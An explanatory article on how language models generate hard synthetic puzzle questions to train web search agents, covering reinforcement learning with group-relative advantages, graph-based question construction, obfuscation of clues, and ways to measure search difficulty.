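# Synthetic questions for training web search agents, and how far they differ from what people ask

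## Search agents and the questions they are trained on

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by running web searches, opening pages and reasoning over what it finds. Commercial products such as OpenAI's Deep Research work this way, and many research groups publish open versions. Developers train models to do this on questions with reference answers, and other language models now write most of those questions.

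Synthetic training questions are typically puzzles. One of the roughly 20,000 published in *ORBIT* (Thakur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is about the exact runtime of a 2017 animated film set inside a smartphone's messaging app. The other clues are a director who had made sequels in children's franchises, a hero whose facial expression malfunctions, a voice actor from an acclaimed sitcom, and a studio that later won an Oscar for a Spider-Man film. The answer is 86 minutes. Few people would type such a question into a search box, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

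### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop that most search agents run on. The model writes a thought, then an action, then receives an observation, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. A thought only adds text to the context, the running record that the model reads before writing more. Actions let the agent interact with the outside world. In the original experiments, it could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer.

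Newer agents usually work on the open web with two main tools. In *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the search tool returns ten Google results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. The other tool takes an address and a question about the page. A second model reads the page and returns only the answer, which keeps long pages from filling up the agent's context.

Reduced to its first clue, the film puzzle becomes "How long is the 2017 animated film set inside a smartphone's messaging app?" An agent might begin with the thought that it must identify the film before looking for a running time. It searches for the description, and the observation is a list of results, several of which name *The Emoji Movie*. Its next thought notes the candidate and the missing running time. It opens a page about the film, asks for the running time, and gets back 86 minutes. In a final thought,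 it checks that the year and setting fit, then answers. The full record, from question to answer, is called a trajectory. This one has two actions, the search and the page visit. Liu and colleagues allowed their agent up to 100 actions, and by the end of training it used about 16 on average.

A search agent's run is one long stretch of text. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model writes until it completes a search request, the software stops it and pastes in the retrieved passages, and the model continues from there. Trainers leave out the pasted passages when they calculate how to adjust the model. Otherwise, it would learn to predict web pages it didn't write.

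Developers also use synthetic instructions to train agents that click, type and fill in forms. In *Explorer*, Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025) generated 94,000 successful trajectories for tasks such as converting dollars to euros on a currency site. In *Adapting Web Agents with Synthetic Supervision*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) did something similar for websites new to the agent. The disputes over puzzle questions mainly concern agents that answer questions.

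### Imitation, then trial and error

Training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a stronger one. The stronger model attempts each question, and the developers keep the trajectories that reached the right answer. Training then raises the probability that the model will produce the stronger model's exact words in each thought and action, given everything that came before. Yao and colleagues tried an early version with 3,000 correct trajectories. Before fine-tuning, their smaller models did worse with the thought-and-action format than with any of the three simpler methods tested, but afterwards they did best with it.

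A correct answer is only a rough test of a trajectory, since an agent can search aimlessly for thirty steps and then find the fact it needed by chance. *Iris* (AllSpark Team, 2026) therefore also discards trajectories that repeat the same steps or use too few tool calls. A judge model then marks up to a tenth of the turns in each trajectory as poor. The agent still sees those turns during training but does not learn to copy them.

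Reinforcement learning, the second stage, requires questions and reference answers but no demonstrations. The agent attempts each question several times, a judge (usually another language model) compares each final answer with the reference, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Liu and colleagues used about 12,000 questions, with eight attempts at each, and their agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of very hard search puzzles, rose from 7.9% to 15.7%. In the plain version of the method, each attempt gets a single score at the end, however long it is, and the score doesn't show which searches helped.

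Not every team follows this order. The *Iris* team alternates the two stages. After each round of reinforcement learning, it selects the questions that the agent solved in at most half of its attempts, and fine-tunes the agent on the shortest acceptable successful attempt for each. Jayadas and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning stage and applied only reinforcement learning to a very small model that its maker had already prepared for general use. The model's average score across seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 9.2% to 35.2%.

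### What a group of attempts can teach

Most of these projects use a method called group relative policy optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The agent makes a group of attempts at one question, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Training compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same question.

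Suppose the agent tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. Nothing important hangs on the choice.)

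If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The developers have then paid for eight full searches, and the agent has learned nothing from their rewards.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Sum of all eight, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
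| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column roughly measures how strongly a question affects the model's training update. It equals 2G√(p(1 − p)) for a group of G attempts with a share p correct, and it peaks when the agent succeeds half the time. This explains the preference for questions of medium difficulty, where difficulty is always relative to the agent being trained.

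*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a general-purpose model, ran its agent eight times on each candidate question. The agent never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%, so it could learn nothing from nearly half of them. *Rufus-Air* kept those solved one, two or three times. This filter and an earlier one, which removed questions the model could answer from memory, cut 36,614 candidates to about 2,200.

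That range sits a little below the peak in the table, presumably to leave room for the agent to improve before a question becomes too easy. At the hard end, though, where only one attempt in eight succeeds, all the positive signal comes from that attempt, which may have been a lucky guess. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, describes the signal from such groups of attempts as sparse and noisy.

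Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the rewards. The judge in the *Rufus-Air* project gives partial credit and sometimes grades the same answer differently. In a group of sixteen, if one attempt gets 0.1 and the rest get zero, the division gives that attempt an advantage of +3.75, the same as if it had been the only fully correct answer. The team dropped the division and only subtracted the mean. In a paired test, the run without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, and the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7. Dropping the division does not change the zeros at the top and bottom of the table, because subtracting the mean from identical rewards already gives zero.

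Short answers are also preferred because they are easier to grade. Each training step in that project produced 512 trajectories, so the 40-step run produced about 20,000 answers. Only software can grade answers at that pace, and it can check a date or a name more easily than a page of advice. Grading can be too strict, however. Jayadas and colleagues compared three reward rules and found that requiring a word-for-word match did worst in every comparison, even when they measured success by word-for-word matches. They expected the rule to matter because a strict rule gives more attempts the same score of zero, and under the formula the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all score the same.

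### Why hand-written questions ran short

Training therefore requires thousands of questions that the agent gets right only some of the time, with answers that a machine can check. The older collections are large enough. Natural Questions, built from queries people typed into Google, has more than 300,000 training pairs, and HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on more than one Wikipedia passage, has over 100,000. But Thakur and colleagues class both as easy because one or two searches are enough to answer them. For a strong agent, many of these questions will fall in the bottom row of the table. The *Iris* team similarly complains that naturally occurring web questions rarely require both knowledge outside the model's memory and evidence from several sources.

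People can write harder questions, but slowly. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,007 questions that each draw on about 13 documents from Wikipedia and US government data. It took nine annotators, and at least four of them reviewed every question. A thousand questions are enough for a respectable test but too few for much training, especially since screening as severe as Rufus-Air's would leave about sixty. Liu and colleagues call the cost of manual writing "prohibitively high" for large-scale training, which is the standard justification for using language models to write the questions instead.

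### BrowseComp and writing backwards

Many of those models write in the style of BrowseComp, a test for search agents that OpenAI released in April 2025, with 1,266 questions written by people. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes the procedure. The writer starts with the answer, which is a person, place or thing, and picks properties that together identify only it. The question lists those properties and asks for the answer. One example asks for the title of a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement.

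Checking a proposed title takes a few minutes of reading the cast's biographies, but finding the title means searching through a decade of television. Thakur and colleagues call this an inverted question. The format is attractive because the searches are hard but the answers are easy to mark. The drawback is that the writer knows one series fits the clues but can't be sure it is the only one without checking all the others.

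OpenAI's writers also screened questions for difficulty. A second person had to fail to find the answer within ten minutes, and ChatGPT (with and without browsing) and an early version of Deep Research had to fail too. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later benchmark on the same pattern, researchers found that annotators solved only 30% of BrowseComp questions even when asked to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

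BrowseComp measures persistence on questions that most people would abandon. Its format excludes long answers and requests so vague that the agent should first find out what the person means. Liu and colleagues grant that questions this hard are "rare in typical use cases", but argue that agents need them to become better than people at finding information. BrowseComp has also shaped training data. Liu and colleagues included three of its questions as examples in the prompt for the model that writes their puzzles, and Thakur and colleagues took 12 of their 15 subject areas from it.

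### Needs, queries and task distributions

Comparing such puzzles with what people ask takes some care over words. An information need is what a person wants to find out or decide. A query is what the person types. Somebody who types "emoji movie length" may want to know whether the film will be over before a child's bedtime, and the query says nothing about bedtime. A puzzle question has no such gap, because its author began with the answer and nobody is waiting to use it. (The agent's own requests to a search engine are often called queries too; "searches" keeps the two apart.)

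A task distribution is the mix of topics, forms, difficulties and answer types in a set of questions, with the share of each. Two sets can match in topic and still differ in the kind of answer they call for. In *ORBIT*, the largest subject is science and technology, at 10%, and the smallest is puzzles, at 2.5%. Questions average about 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and answers average three or four. Thakur and colleagues generated questions evenly across 15 subjects and removed the ones that failed verification. The shares therefore depend on how many questions in each subject passed, and they were not based on any count of what people search for.

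## The case for hard puzzles with a single checkable answer

The researchers who write puzzle questions mostly know that people don't ask them. They write them because open agents used to do very badly on hard searches, which they blame on easy training questions. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) made this argument in July 2025, when the open agents in its comparison scored below 4% on BrowseComp and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%. According to the paper, Deep Research had learned to narrow down a huge number of possibilities, and open models had not, because nothing in their training required it.

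These puzzles are also practical because a language model can write hard questions in bulk and, if each has one short answer, another model can grade the attempts.

### Three levels of uncertainty

Li and colleagues sort questions by how uncertain the answer is at the start and how hard it is to reduce that uncertainty. Level 1 questions are low on both, because the model remembers the answer or finds it with one search. Level 2 questions begin with more uncertainty, but the agent always knows what to look up next, however long the chain. For example, to find the birthplace of a named film's director, an agent looks up the film, then the director, then the birthplace.

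Level 3 questions have no clear route to the answer. One BrowseComp question describes a software developer who claimed to have built a solar-powered fridge, enjoyed caving, remembered a conference in Edinburgh and lived "in a hole in the map". It asks which computer the developer bought jointly with their father in the 1980s. The WebSailor agent first tried searches combining the fridge, the caving and the rustic life, but found job listings and pages about refrigerator engineering. It then searched for the phrase about the map and found an interview with the programmer Joey Hess. After checking the fridge and the conference, it found a blog post about the computer, an Atari 130XE. According to Li and colleagues, agents trained only on the two easier levels never learn to search like this.

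Much of the WebSailor paper's evidence comes from comparing its training questions with those for WebDancer, an earlier agent from the same Alibaba laboratory. More than half of the correct trajectories on WebDancer's questions used only two tool calls (searches or page visits), and almost none used more than ten. Many of the correct trajectories on WebSailor's questions used more than five, and some used more than twenty. With browsing tools, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 90.2% of WebDancer's questions, 47.3% of WebSailor's and 26.3% of BrowseComp's. For the open model DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 84.4%, 38.9% and 9.5%.

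Those percentages matter for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If an agent had the same 90.2% chance of success on every question, all eight attempts would succeed about 44% of the time. With a 47.3% chance, all eight would succeed or all eight would fail less than 1% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes both shares larger, but the agent still wastes a lot of searching on the easy set.

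It is less certain that the harder questions produced the better agent. WebSailor's 32B model scored 10.5% on BrowseComp, compared with 2.5% for WebDancer's model of the same size. But Li and colleagues also rewrote the reasoning in the trajectories that WebSailor imitated and changed the reinforcement learning method.

### From a rare entity to a puzzle

To build a question, WebSailor uses a set of rules to pick a rare entity from Wikidata, the open database that supplies facts to Wikipedia. The entity is presumably rare so that the model won't already know much about it. The software then searches the web for the entity, reads pages about it and records its features. From this information, it extracts related entities and the relationships between them. These form the beginning of a graph, with entities as nodes and relationships as edges.

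The software then moves at random to one of the new entities or back to an earlier one, and gathers features and related entities again. It repeats this until the graph has a preset number of edges. If it always moved to the newest entity, it would build a chain, which produces a Level 2 question. Going back creates branches, and sometimes several routes between the same entities.

The software samples a subgraph, which is a small connected set of nodes and edges, and a model writes a question and an answer from it. Sampling makes it possible to produce questions in bulk, because even a small graph contains many subgraphs. A graph with 20 edges contains 15,504 sets of five edges, and a graph with 100 edges contains about 75 million. Most of those sets aren't connected, but many are.

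Finally, the model makes the clues vague, a step called obfuscation. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", an institution's founder becomes someone with the initial F, and a precise market share becomes "less than 1%".

One published example concerns an early Christian poet who died around the middle of the fifth century. The question asks for the name of a scientific record of past environmental conditions that ends in the year of his death. The answer is a tree-ring chronology for the years 300 to 450. Only the year 450 connects the poet to the tree rings. The link is true, but it is hard to imagine anyone needing it, and a random walk through facts will find many like it.

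Li and colleagues report that people could not solve such questions within about two hours, and that OpenAI's o3 needed up to 40 tool calls for some of them. They also admit that some of the difficulty is spurious, because they inspected the questions by hand and found that the clues did not always lead to a single answer. They guarantee only that the reference answer satisfies the clues. An agent that finds a different answer that fits equally well is still marked wrong, and training then makes it less likely to repeat a good search. The other published example asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, but its reference answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which looks like a mistake.

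### Denser graphs and real links

A graph grown outward from one seed tends to look like a tree, with branches that split and never meet. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSailor-V2*, regard this as a weakness, because facts in the real world often form loops. Suppose a painter's teacher designed a monument to the painter's brother. A question can describe each of these three people through the other two, so the agent can't identify any one of them first. In the new version, the software looks for extra links between entities to make the graph denser and create loops.

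For the first version, the team tried to list every subgraph of a given size, which became impossible once the graph had so many links. The new version instead collects connected subgraphs through random walks, which move from node to node along the links. The Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, a standard test for matching shapes, helps keep the collection varied.

Li and colleagues also varied which entity was the answer. In a star-shaped subgraph, a hub entity links to four others, the tips, which have no links among themselves. The answer can be either the hub or a tip. If every question asked about the hub, agents would only see problems that require combining several facts about a central entity. So the team identified the distinct kinds of position in each shape and spread the questions evenly among them.

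They also argue that obfuscation alone exercises only some of the skills an agent needs. They say they added other kinds of uncertainty but don't list them. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on another search agent from the same laboratory, gives one example. It describes making questions harder through a series of controlled operations on the graph, such as merging entities with similar attributes. Presumably a clue then fits several entities, and the agent has to keep track of them all until another clue separates them.

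*OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds questions from existing links between web pages, starting with about 68 gigabytes of pages in English and 9 gigabytes in Chinese. The software picks a seed page at random and follows its outgoing links to a chosen number of further pages. A model identifies the seed page's main topic, which becomes the answer, and condenses all the pages into a small graph of entities related to that topic. It then writes a question that should require several steps through the graph. A separate step produces a vague description of each entity, and the model rewrites the question using these descriptions. Two automatic checks then keep only the questions that a strong model gets wrong from memory but right when given the graph.

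Because the seed page links to the other pages, the model has less opportunity to invent connections. The number of linked pages also sets the difficulty, since more pages mean more facts to combine. *Iris* used nearly the same steps in September 2026.

A follow-up, *OpenSeeker-v2* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026), collected more pages around each seed, gave the agent more tools and discarded trajectories with too few tool calls. The average trajectory grew from about 47 steps to about 65. The agent's BrowseComp score rose from 29.5% to 46.0%, even though it trained on slightly fewer examples (10,600 instead of 11,700). The earlier score came from only 200 questions, but its standard error of about three points is far too small to explain the gain.

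This is better evidence for hard training material than the comparison with WebDancer, because both versions used supervised fine-tuning alone on the same starting model. It still doesn't isolate the effect of harder questions, because the team made three changes at once and the extra tools alone could raise a score.

### Making clues vague without making them false

Search engines are good at matching names and numbers, so if a question contains a rare name, one search may lead straight to the right page. Obfuscation makes this harder by disguising such details. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) lists five ways to disguise an exact value: naming a broader category, widening a range, describing a property of the value, encoding it in arithmetic, or saying what it is not. Widening the range turns 1863 into "the second half of the nineteenth century", while arithmetic might turn it into "a year whose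 digits add up to 18".

Each change allows more candidates. Replacing one year with a half-century multiplies the possible years by 50, so the remaining clues have to rule out more of them. A good puzzle therefore needs several clues that each fit many candidates, with only one candidate fitting them all.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, turn this into a formal condition. Their example asks for the release year of a film with three actors. The question identifies the actors only by other roles: Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker in the 1969 version of *The Italian Job*. They are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Call the sets of films in which they appeared C₁, C₂ and C₃, and let f give a film's release year. The software looks for clues that satisfy two conditions:

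|f(Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ)| ≥ 2 for every pair of clues

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃ = {the target film}

The first condition is that any two of the actors must have appeared together in films from at least two different years, so an agent that ignores one clue can't be sure of the answer. For instance, Hardy and Caine were both in *Inception* (2010), and Oldman and Caine were both in *Batman Begins* (2005). The second condition is that only one film may have all three actors. That film is *The Dark Knight Rises*, so the answer is 2012.

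The software blurs the clues only after that, in two stages. It first replaces the entities furthest from the answer with broader descriptions, then makes the relationships, dates and places along the way less specific. Chen and colleagues say that uniqueness holds only among the candidates their software has inspected. For three filmographies, that is nearly as good as proof, but for a question about an unnamed musician or a minor institution, the software may have missed some candidates.

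*DeepResearch-9K* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) has 3,000 questions at each of three levels of obfuscation. The lightest level might turn Beijing into "the capital of China". The moderate level removes proper names, exact dates and exact places for one or two key entities. At the highest level, the writing model must remove them throughout and fit the whole chain of entities into a dense one-paragraph question that should take at least 15 separate searches. The average number of tool calls rose from 4.3 at the lightest level to 10.7 at the moderate level and 20.2 at the highest, but the chains also got longer, so obfuscation accounts for only part of the increase.

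The sample question that Wu and colleagues print shows how a vague clue can become a false one. The clues lead from Moses to the monastery at the foot of Mount Sinai, and then to the Codex Sinaiticus, one of the oldest surviving biblical manuscripts. The solver must then name the academic library that holds parts of the manuscript, in a city "once divided during the Cold War". The reference answer is Leipzig University Library. Leipzig was in East Germany, but the divided city was Berlin, so a more careful agent would have searched there. The agent in the sample trajectory decided that Leipzig fitted the clue well enough and got the question right.

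### Exploring freely, then removing clues

*WebExplorer* (Liu et al., September 2025) drops the explicit graph and the rules for choosing which node to expand next. It gives a strong model a seed topic from Wikipedia, such as the Brazil national football team, and three BrowseComp questions as examples. The model chooses what to search for and read, decides when it has enough information, and writes a question with "subtle and blurred clues" and one exact answer.

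These first drafts were too easy. Claude-4-Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered 86.6% of them correctly, compared with 12.2% of BrowseComp's questions. The drafts contained too many names, dates and other details that an agent could search for directly. Earlier methods made questions harder by adding more facts, which also made them longer and less natural. Liu and colleagues instead give the question-writing model its draft and the full record of its exploration, and tell it to delete some clues, make others vaguer and replace names with new descriptions. The model does this for five rounds, and the answer has to stay the same.

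One draft starts from the deciding match of the 1950 World Cup, in Rio de Janeiro. The referee, George Reader, was chairman of Southampton by 1976, when the club beat Manchester United in the final of the FA Cup, England's main knockout competition. Bobby Stokes, who came from a district of Portsmouth, scored the only goal. Both versions of the question ask when he scored, and the answer to both is "83rd minute".

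| Step | Initial clue | Clue after evolution |
|---|---|---|
| World Cup | A match whose attendance is still a World Cup record | A World Cup that ended without a knockout final |
| Referee | The oldest person to referee a World Cup final, and chairman of a club exactly 26 years later | A match official who later "guided" a club to victory |
| Cup final | His club beat Manchester United in an FA Cup final | A Second Division club beat a First Division giant, at the last such final the monarch attended |
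| Goalscorer | He came from an area that joined its city in 1920, and he died at 44 | The club he supported as a child had rejected him, and he came from a district that joined an old naval port about 1920 |

With the initial version, an agent can search for the record attendance, find 1950, add 26 and go straight to the 1976 final. The evolved version omits the record, the 26 years and Manchester United, so the agent has to find out what the referee did in later life. It can also skip the World Cup by working backwards from the few Second Division clubs that have won the cup, which is a shortcut. The evolved question is also a little less accurate, because Reader was the club's chairman and "guided" could easily lead an agent to look for its manager.

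Over the whole set, evolution reduced Claude-4-Sonnet's accuracy from 86.6% to 67.1% and increased its average number of tool-calling turns from 7.9 to 9.9. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, while the number of turns rose by only about a quarter. Some of the new failures may come from questions that now have more than one good answer, because Liu and colleagues rely on the prompt to keep answers unique.

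Other results in the same test suggest that accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude-4-Sonnet answered 62.0% of WebDancer's questions correctly, a smaller share than for the evolved WebExplorer questions, yet it used an average of only 5.4 turns on them. Li and colleagues had dismissed these WebDancer questions as easy because o4-mini solved 90.2% of them. Claude's accuracy was by far the lowest on WebSailor's questions, at 35.0%, but they took an average of 8.2 turns, fewer than WebExplorer's. A low score can mean that a question needs a lot of searching, but it can also mean that the question is ambiguous or the reference answer is wrong.

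### The mix of questions that results

The way these projects generate questions determines most of their task distribution, though none of them sets out to choose one. Seeds determine the subjects. WebSailor takes rare entities from Wikidata, WebExplorer takes entities from Wikipedia, and DeepResearch-9K takes them from older question sets such as HotpotQA, itself built from Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues describe their data as entirely Wikipedia-like knowledge. OpenSeeker covers a wider range of subjects because it samples ordinary web pages, but its answer is still the topic of a page. None of these sources naturally leads to questions about a person's own circumstances.

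These puzzles are modeled on BrowseComp questions. The WebExplorer prompt gives the model three examples of good questions, and each draft then goes through five rounds of evolution to bring it closer to that style. Wu and colleagues had a language model analyze questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark derived from BrowseComp, and based their guidelines on the results.

The kind of answer a training question can have depends on how answers are marked. In WebExplorer's training, the judge, DeepSeek-V3, gives 1 point for a correct answer and up to 0.2 more for the right format. Comparing answers with a reference works for an answer like "83rd minute", which is short and will be the same next year. It doesn't work for a question about which of two job offers to accept, and a question about today's cheapest flight would need a new reference answer every few hours.

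In return, researchers get many questions for little human effort. Liu and colleagues produced about 40,000. Wu and colleagues paid about $200 in search fees for their 9,000, or a little over two cents each. They call this low-cost, although the whole procedure also took about 8,064 hours on A100 graphics processors, nearly an hour per question.

Some researchers think uniformity is another advantage of synthetic questions. When Li and colleagues trained the second version of WebSailor on BrowseComp questions, it did substantially worse than when they trained it on synthetic ones. They guess that synthetic questions follow a more consistent pattern, which a model can learn, while questions written by people are noisier and too few to show one. They give no figures, and the small number of questions might alone explain the result. But if they are right, the regularity that makes synthetic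 questions unlike real requests also helps make them good for training.

Liu and colleagues defend training on questions that people rarely ask. They considered questions somewhat easier than BrowseComp's sufficient, because most open models at the time scored below 20% on that benchmark. They also report that their agent improved on other kinds of benchmark, and take this as a sign that the skill carries over.

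Training on hard puzzles has improved agents' ability to solve them, as its supporters hoped. The best WebSailor agent scored 12.0% on BrowseComp in July 2025. By September 2026, the larger of the two *Iris* agents scored 88.6%, close to the 91.2% scored by Kimi-K3, the strongest model in that comparison. Part of the improvement comes from stronger starting models, and part from software that clears the agent's context when it fills up and lets it start the question again. Without that software, the *Iris* agent scored 72.6%.

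## The case for judging difficulty by how agents actually search

Methods like WebSailor's make puzzles harder by adding facts, links between the facts, and vague wording. These additions shape the search that the question's author has in mind, but an agent can search differently. A question with a dozen clues is easy if one of them leads straight to the answer. Some researchers therefore judge difficulty by running an agent on a question and examining what it does.

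*FORT-Searcher* gives the fullest version of this view. The paper appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added new tests. FORT is the paper's method for producing questions, and FORT-Searcher is the agent trained on those questions.

### The cheapest route to an answer

When a question has several clues and exactly one correct answer, any subset of the clues leaves a pool of candidates that fit. A subset is identifying if its pool contains only the correct answer. The full set of clues is always identifying, but a smaller subset may be too.

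For an identifying subset P, let Q(P) be the smallest number of searches that could produce evidence that the answer fits every clue in P. Each search may use only names and numbers that appear in the question or in text the agent has already retrieved. Q* is the cost of the cheapest identifying route:

Q* = min Q(P), taken over every identifying subset P

The paper then imagines an agent that knows nothing relevant beforehand and never guesses. If D is the lowest average number of searches with which such an agent can answer the question, then

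D ≥ Q*

The agent stops only after it has confirmed some identifying subset P, which takes at least Q(P) searches. No Q(P) is smaller than Q*, so the agent always makes at least Q* searches.

Suppose a puzzle asks for the name of a footbridge (an invented one) and gives five clues:

1. It opened in the second half of the nineteenth century.
2. Its designer had trained as a shipbuilder.
3. A flood closed it for less than a year.
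4. It crosses a river that gave its name to a football club.
5. Its railings have 1,312 brass acorns on them.

Each of the first four clues fits dozens of bridges, and all four together still leave two or three. The author expects an agent to need about six searches to work through them and then pick the right bridge by its railings. But the fifth clue fits only one bridge, and a search for "footbridge 1,312 brass acorns" brings up its page. That clue is an identifying subset on its own, with Q(P) = 1. No route can be shorter than one search, so Q* is 1, and it would stay 1 even if the author added twenty more clues about the bridge's history.

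To repair the puzzle, the author might change the last clue to "its railings have a plant motif". Suppose any four clues now fit at least two bridges, so it takes all five to identify the right one. Q(P) then has two lower bounds. The first comes from how widely the evidence is scattered. If it takes at least four searches to collect the pages that confirm all five clues, Q(P) is at least four. The second comes from dependency between searches, since the agent can't look up the designer's training until an earlier search has revealed the designer's name. If the longest chain of such searches has three steps, Q(P) is at least three. The larger bound applies, so Q(P) is at least four here.

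D can be much higher than Q*. In the original puzzle, an agent that started with the flood clue might reject forty bridges before it tried the acorn clue. A high Q* guarantees a long search for an agent with no prior knowledge, but the search can also be long when Q* is low.

### Four kinds of shortcut

The paper lists four ways in which the intended search can collapse. The first three in the table lower Q*. The fourth, prior knowledge, leaves Q* unchanged but lets a model that has it search less than an agent without it would need to.

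| Shortcut | In the footbridge puzzle | FORT's control |
|---|---|---|
| One page covers several clues | A local history page gives the opening date, the designer and the flood | Take facts from different kinds of source, and combine facts that no single page states together |
| One clue is too selective | Only one footbridge has acorns on its railings | Choose facts that fit many candidates separately but only one together |
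| The question contains searchable constants | It gives the number 1,312 or names the designer | Withhold names and obfuscate exact values |
| The model knows the answer beforehand | The bridge is famous enough for the model to recognize it | Start from rare entities |

The least obvious of these controls is FORT's use of clues that combine several facts. If two pages each record a different singer performing at the same hall, the clue can be that both singers performed at the same venue. The software might also look up the awards won by each member of a film's cast and write that the film features at least two winners of a given prize. A search engine can't easily match such a clue to a page, because there may be no page that states it.

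The controls reduce shortcuts but don't remove them. For the June version, the team had GPT-5.5 examine 200 successful trajectories on FORT questions and match each clue to the searches made for it. For 40.2% of the clues, those searches left only one or two plausible candidates. The evidence was better scattered, with about nine distinct sources for every ten clues.

### Measuring a search

Nobody can calculate Q* for a question about the open web, because that would require listing every candidate and every possible series of searches. The team instead takes three measurements from trajectories in which the agent answered correctly.

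Solving cost is the average number of searches. Answer hit time is the first round in which the answer, or another accepted form of it, appears in the retrieved text. The answer-before-evidence rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent names the correct answer before it appears in any retrieved text. A model flags these trajectories. Human reviewers confirmed 89 of 100 flagged trajectories and found three missed cases among 100 unflagged ones.

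The revised version of *FORT-Searcher* sampled 200 questions from each of seven open datasets, including its own, and ran an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them. On the questions from OpenSeeker, which builds puzzles from linked web pages, successful attempts took 50.2 searches on average, but the answer was already visible by round 2.5. In 20.0% of those attempts, the agent had named the answer before seeing any evidence.

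The early hit suggests that the agent did most of its searching after a good candidate had appeared in its results, so the number of searches alone may overstate how demanding these questions are. The way OpenSeeker builds questions may explain the early hit. A page usually mentions the things it links to, so one search that matches a few clues could well return the seed page, whose topic is the answer.

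But the gap between 50.2 and 2.5 probably overstates the problem. If the agent sends several searches in one round, the two numbers aren't in the same units. The agent can also see the answer without recognizing it. If the right name appears in a list of thirty candidates in round 2, the agent still has to rule out the other twenty-nine, which is part of the skill trainers want. Even after finding a strong candidate, a real agent can't be sure that a clue fits nothing else, so it has some reason to check the remaining clues.

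FORT's questions had the highest solving cost and the latest answer hit time of the seven datasets. REDSearcher, another set of synthetic puzzles, came closest, and the agent solved its questions about as often. Failed attempts were also longer on FORT's questions, averaging 169.5 searches compared with 135.2 on REDSearcher's. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-397B, showed the same overall pattern.

The comparison somewhat favors FORT, because the team used the same measurements to decide which drafts to repair. A better test is whether agents learn more from FORT's questions. In the team's experiments, agents trained on FORT trajectories scored higher on BrowseComp than agents trained on other trajectories with the same solving effort.

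To find out what each control contributes, the team removed some of them from the pipeline and had the agent attempt 3,000 questions from each version.

| Version of the pipeline | Questions solved | Searches | Round in which the answer first appears | Answer before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All controls | 64.2% | 92.3 | 16.1 | 12.7% |
| Without rare entities | 72.0% | 76.4 | 13.0 | 15.3% |
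| Without combined facts | 67.3% | 78.6 | 14.2 | 13.7% |
| Without obfuscation | 78.8% | 72.7 | 9.3 | 14.8% |
| Without any of six controls | 92.0% | 30.7 | 4.5 | 26.1% |

Of the three controls removed separately, obfuscation delayed the answer most, and rare entities did most to stop the agent from answering from memory. Both results fit the theory. The other three controls were varied sources, less selective facts, and loops in the graph of facts. Removing all six cut the number of searches by two thirds.

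These figures depend heavily on the agent. In the June version, a different agent solved only 29.0% of a sample of 2,000 FORT questions, and its successful attempts took 141.9 searches on average. The samples also differed, but the change suggests that a search count is not a fixed property of a question. Q* also depends on retrieval. It is defined for a particular search tool, and a tool that returns fuller extracts, or a new web page that gathers the scattered facts, can reduce it.

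### Repairing drafts after an agent has tried them

Since the controls can't guarantee a long search, FORT has a strong agent attempt each draft before accepting it. A draft passes only if the agent answers correctly, uses at least 30 searches, first encounters the answer late in the search, and doesn't name it before finding it in the evidence. The team calls this adversarial refinement. If the agent succeeds too quickly, the software finds the clue that gave the answer away and weakens it. If the agent fails, the question may be too vague, so the software makes some clues more specific.

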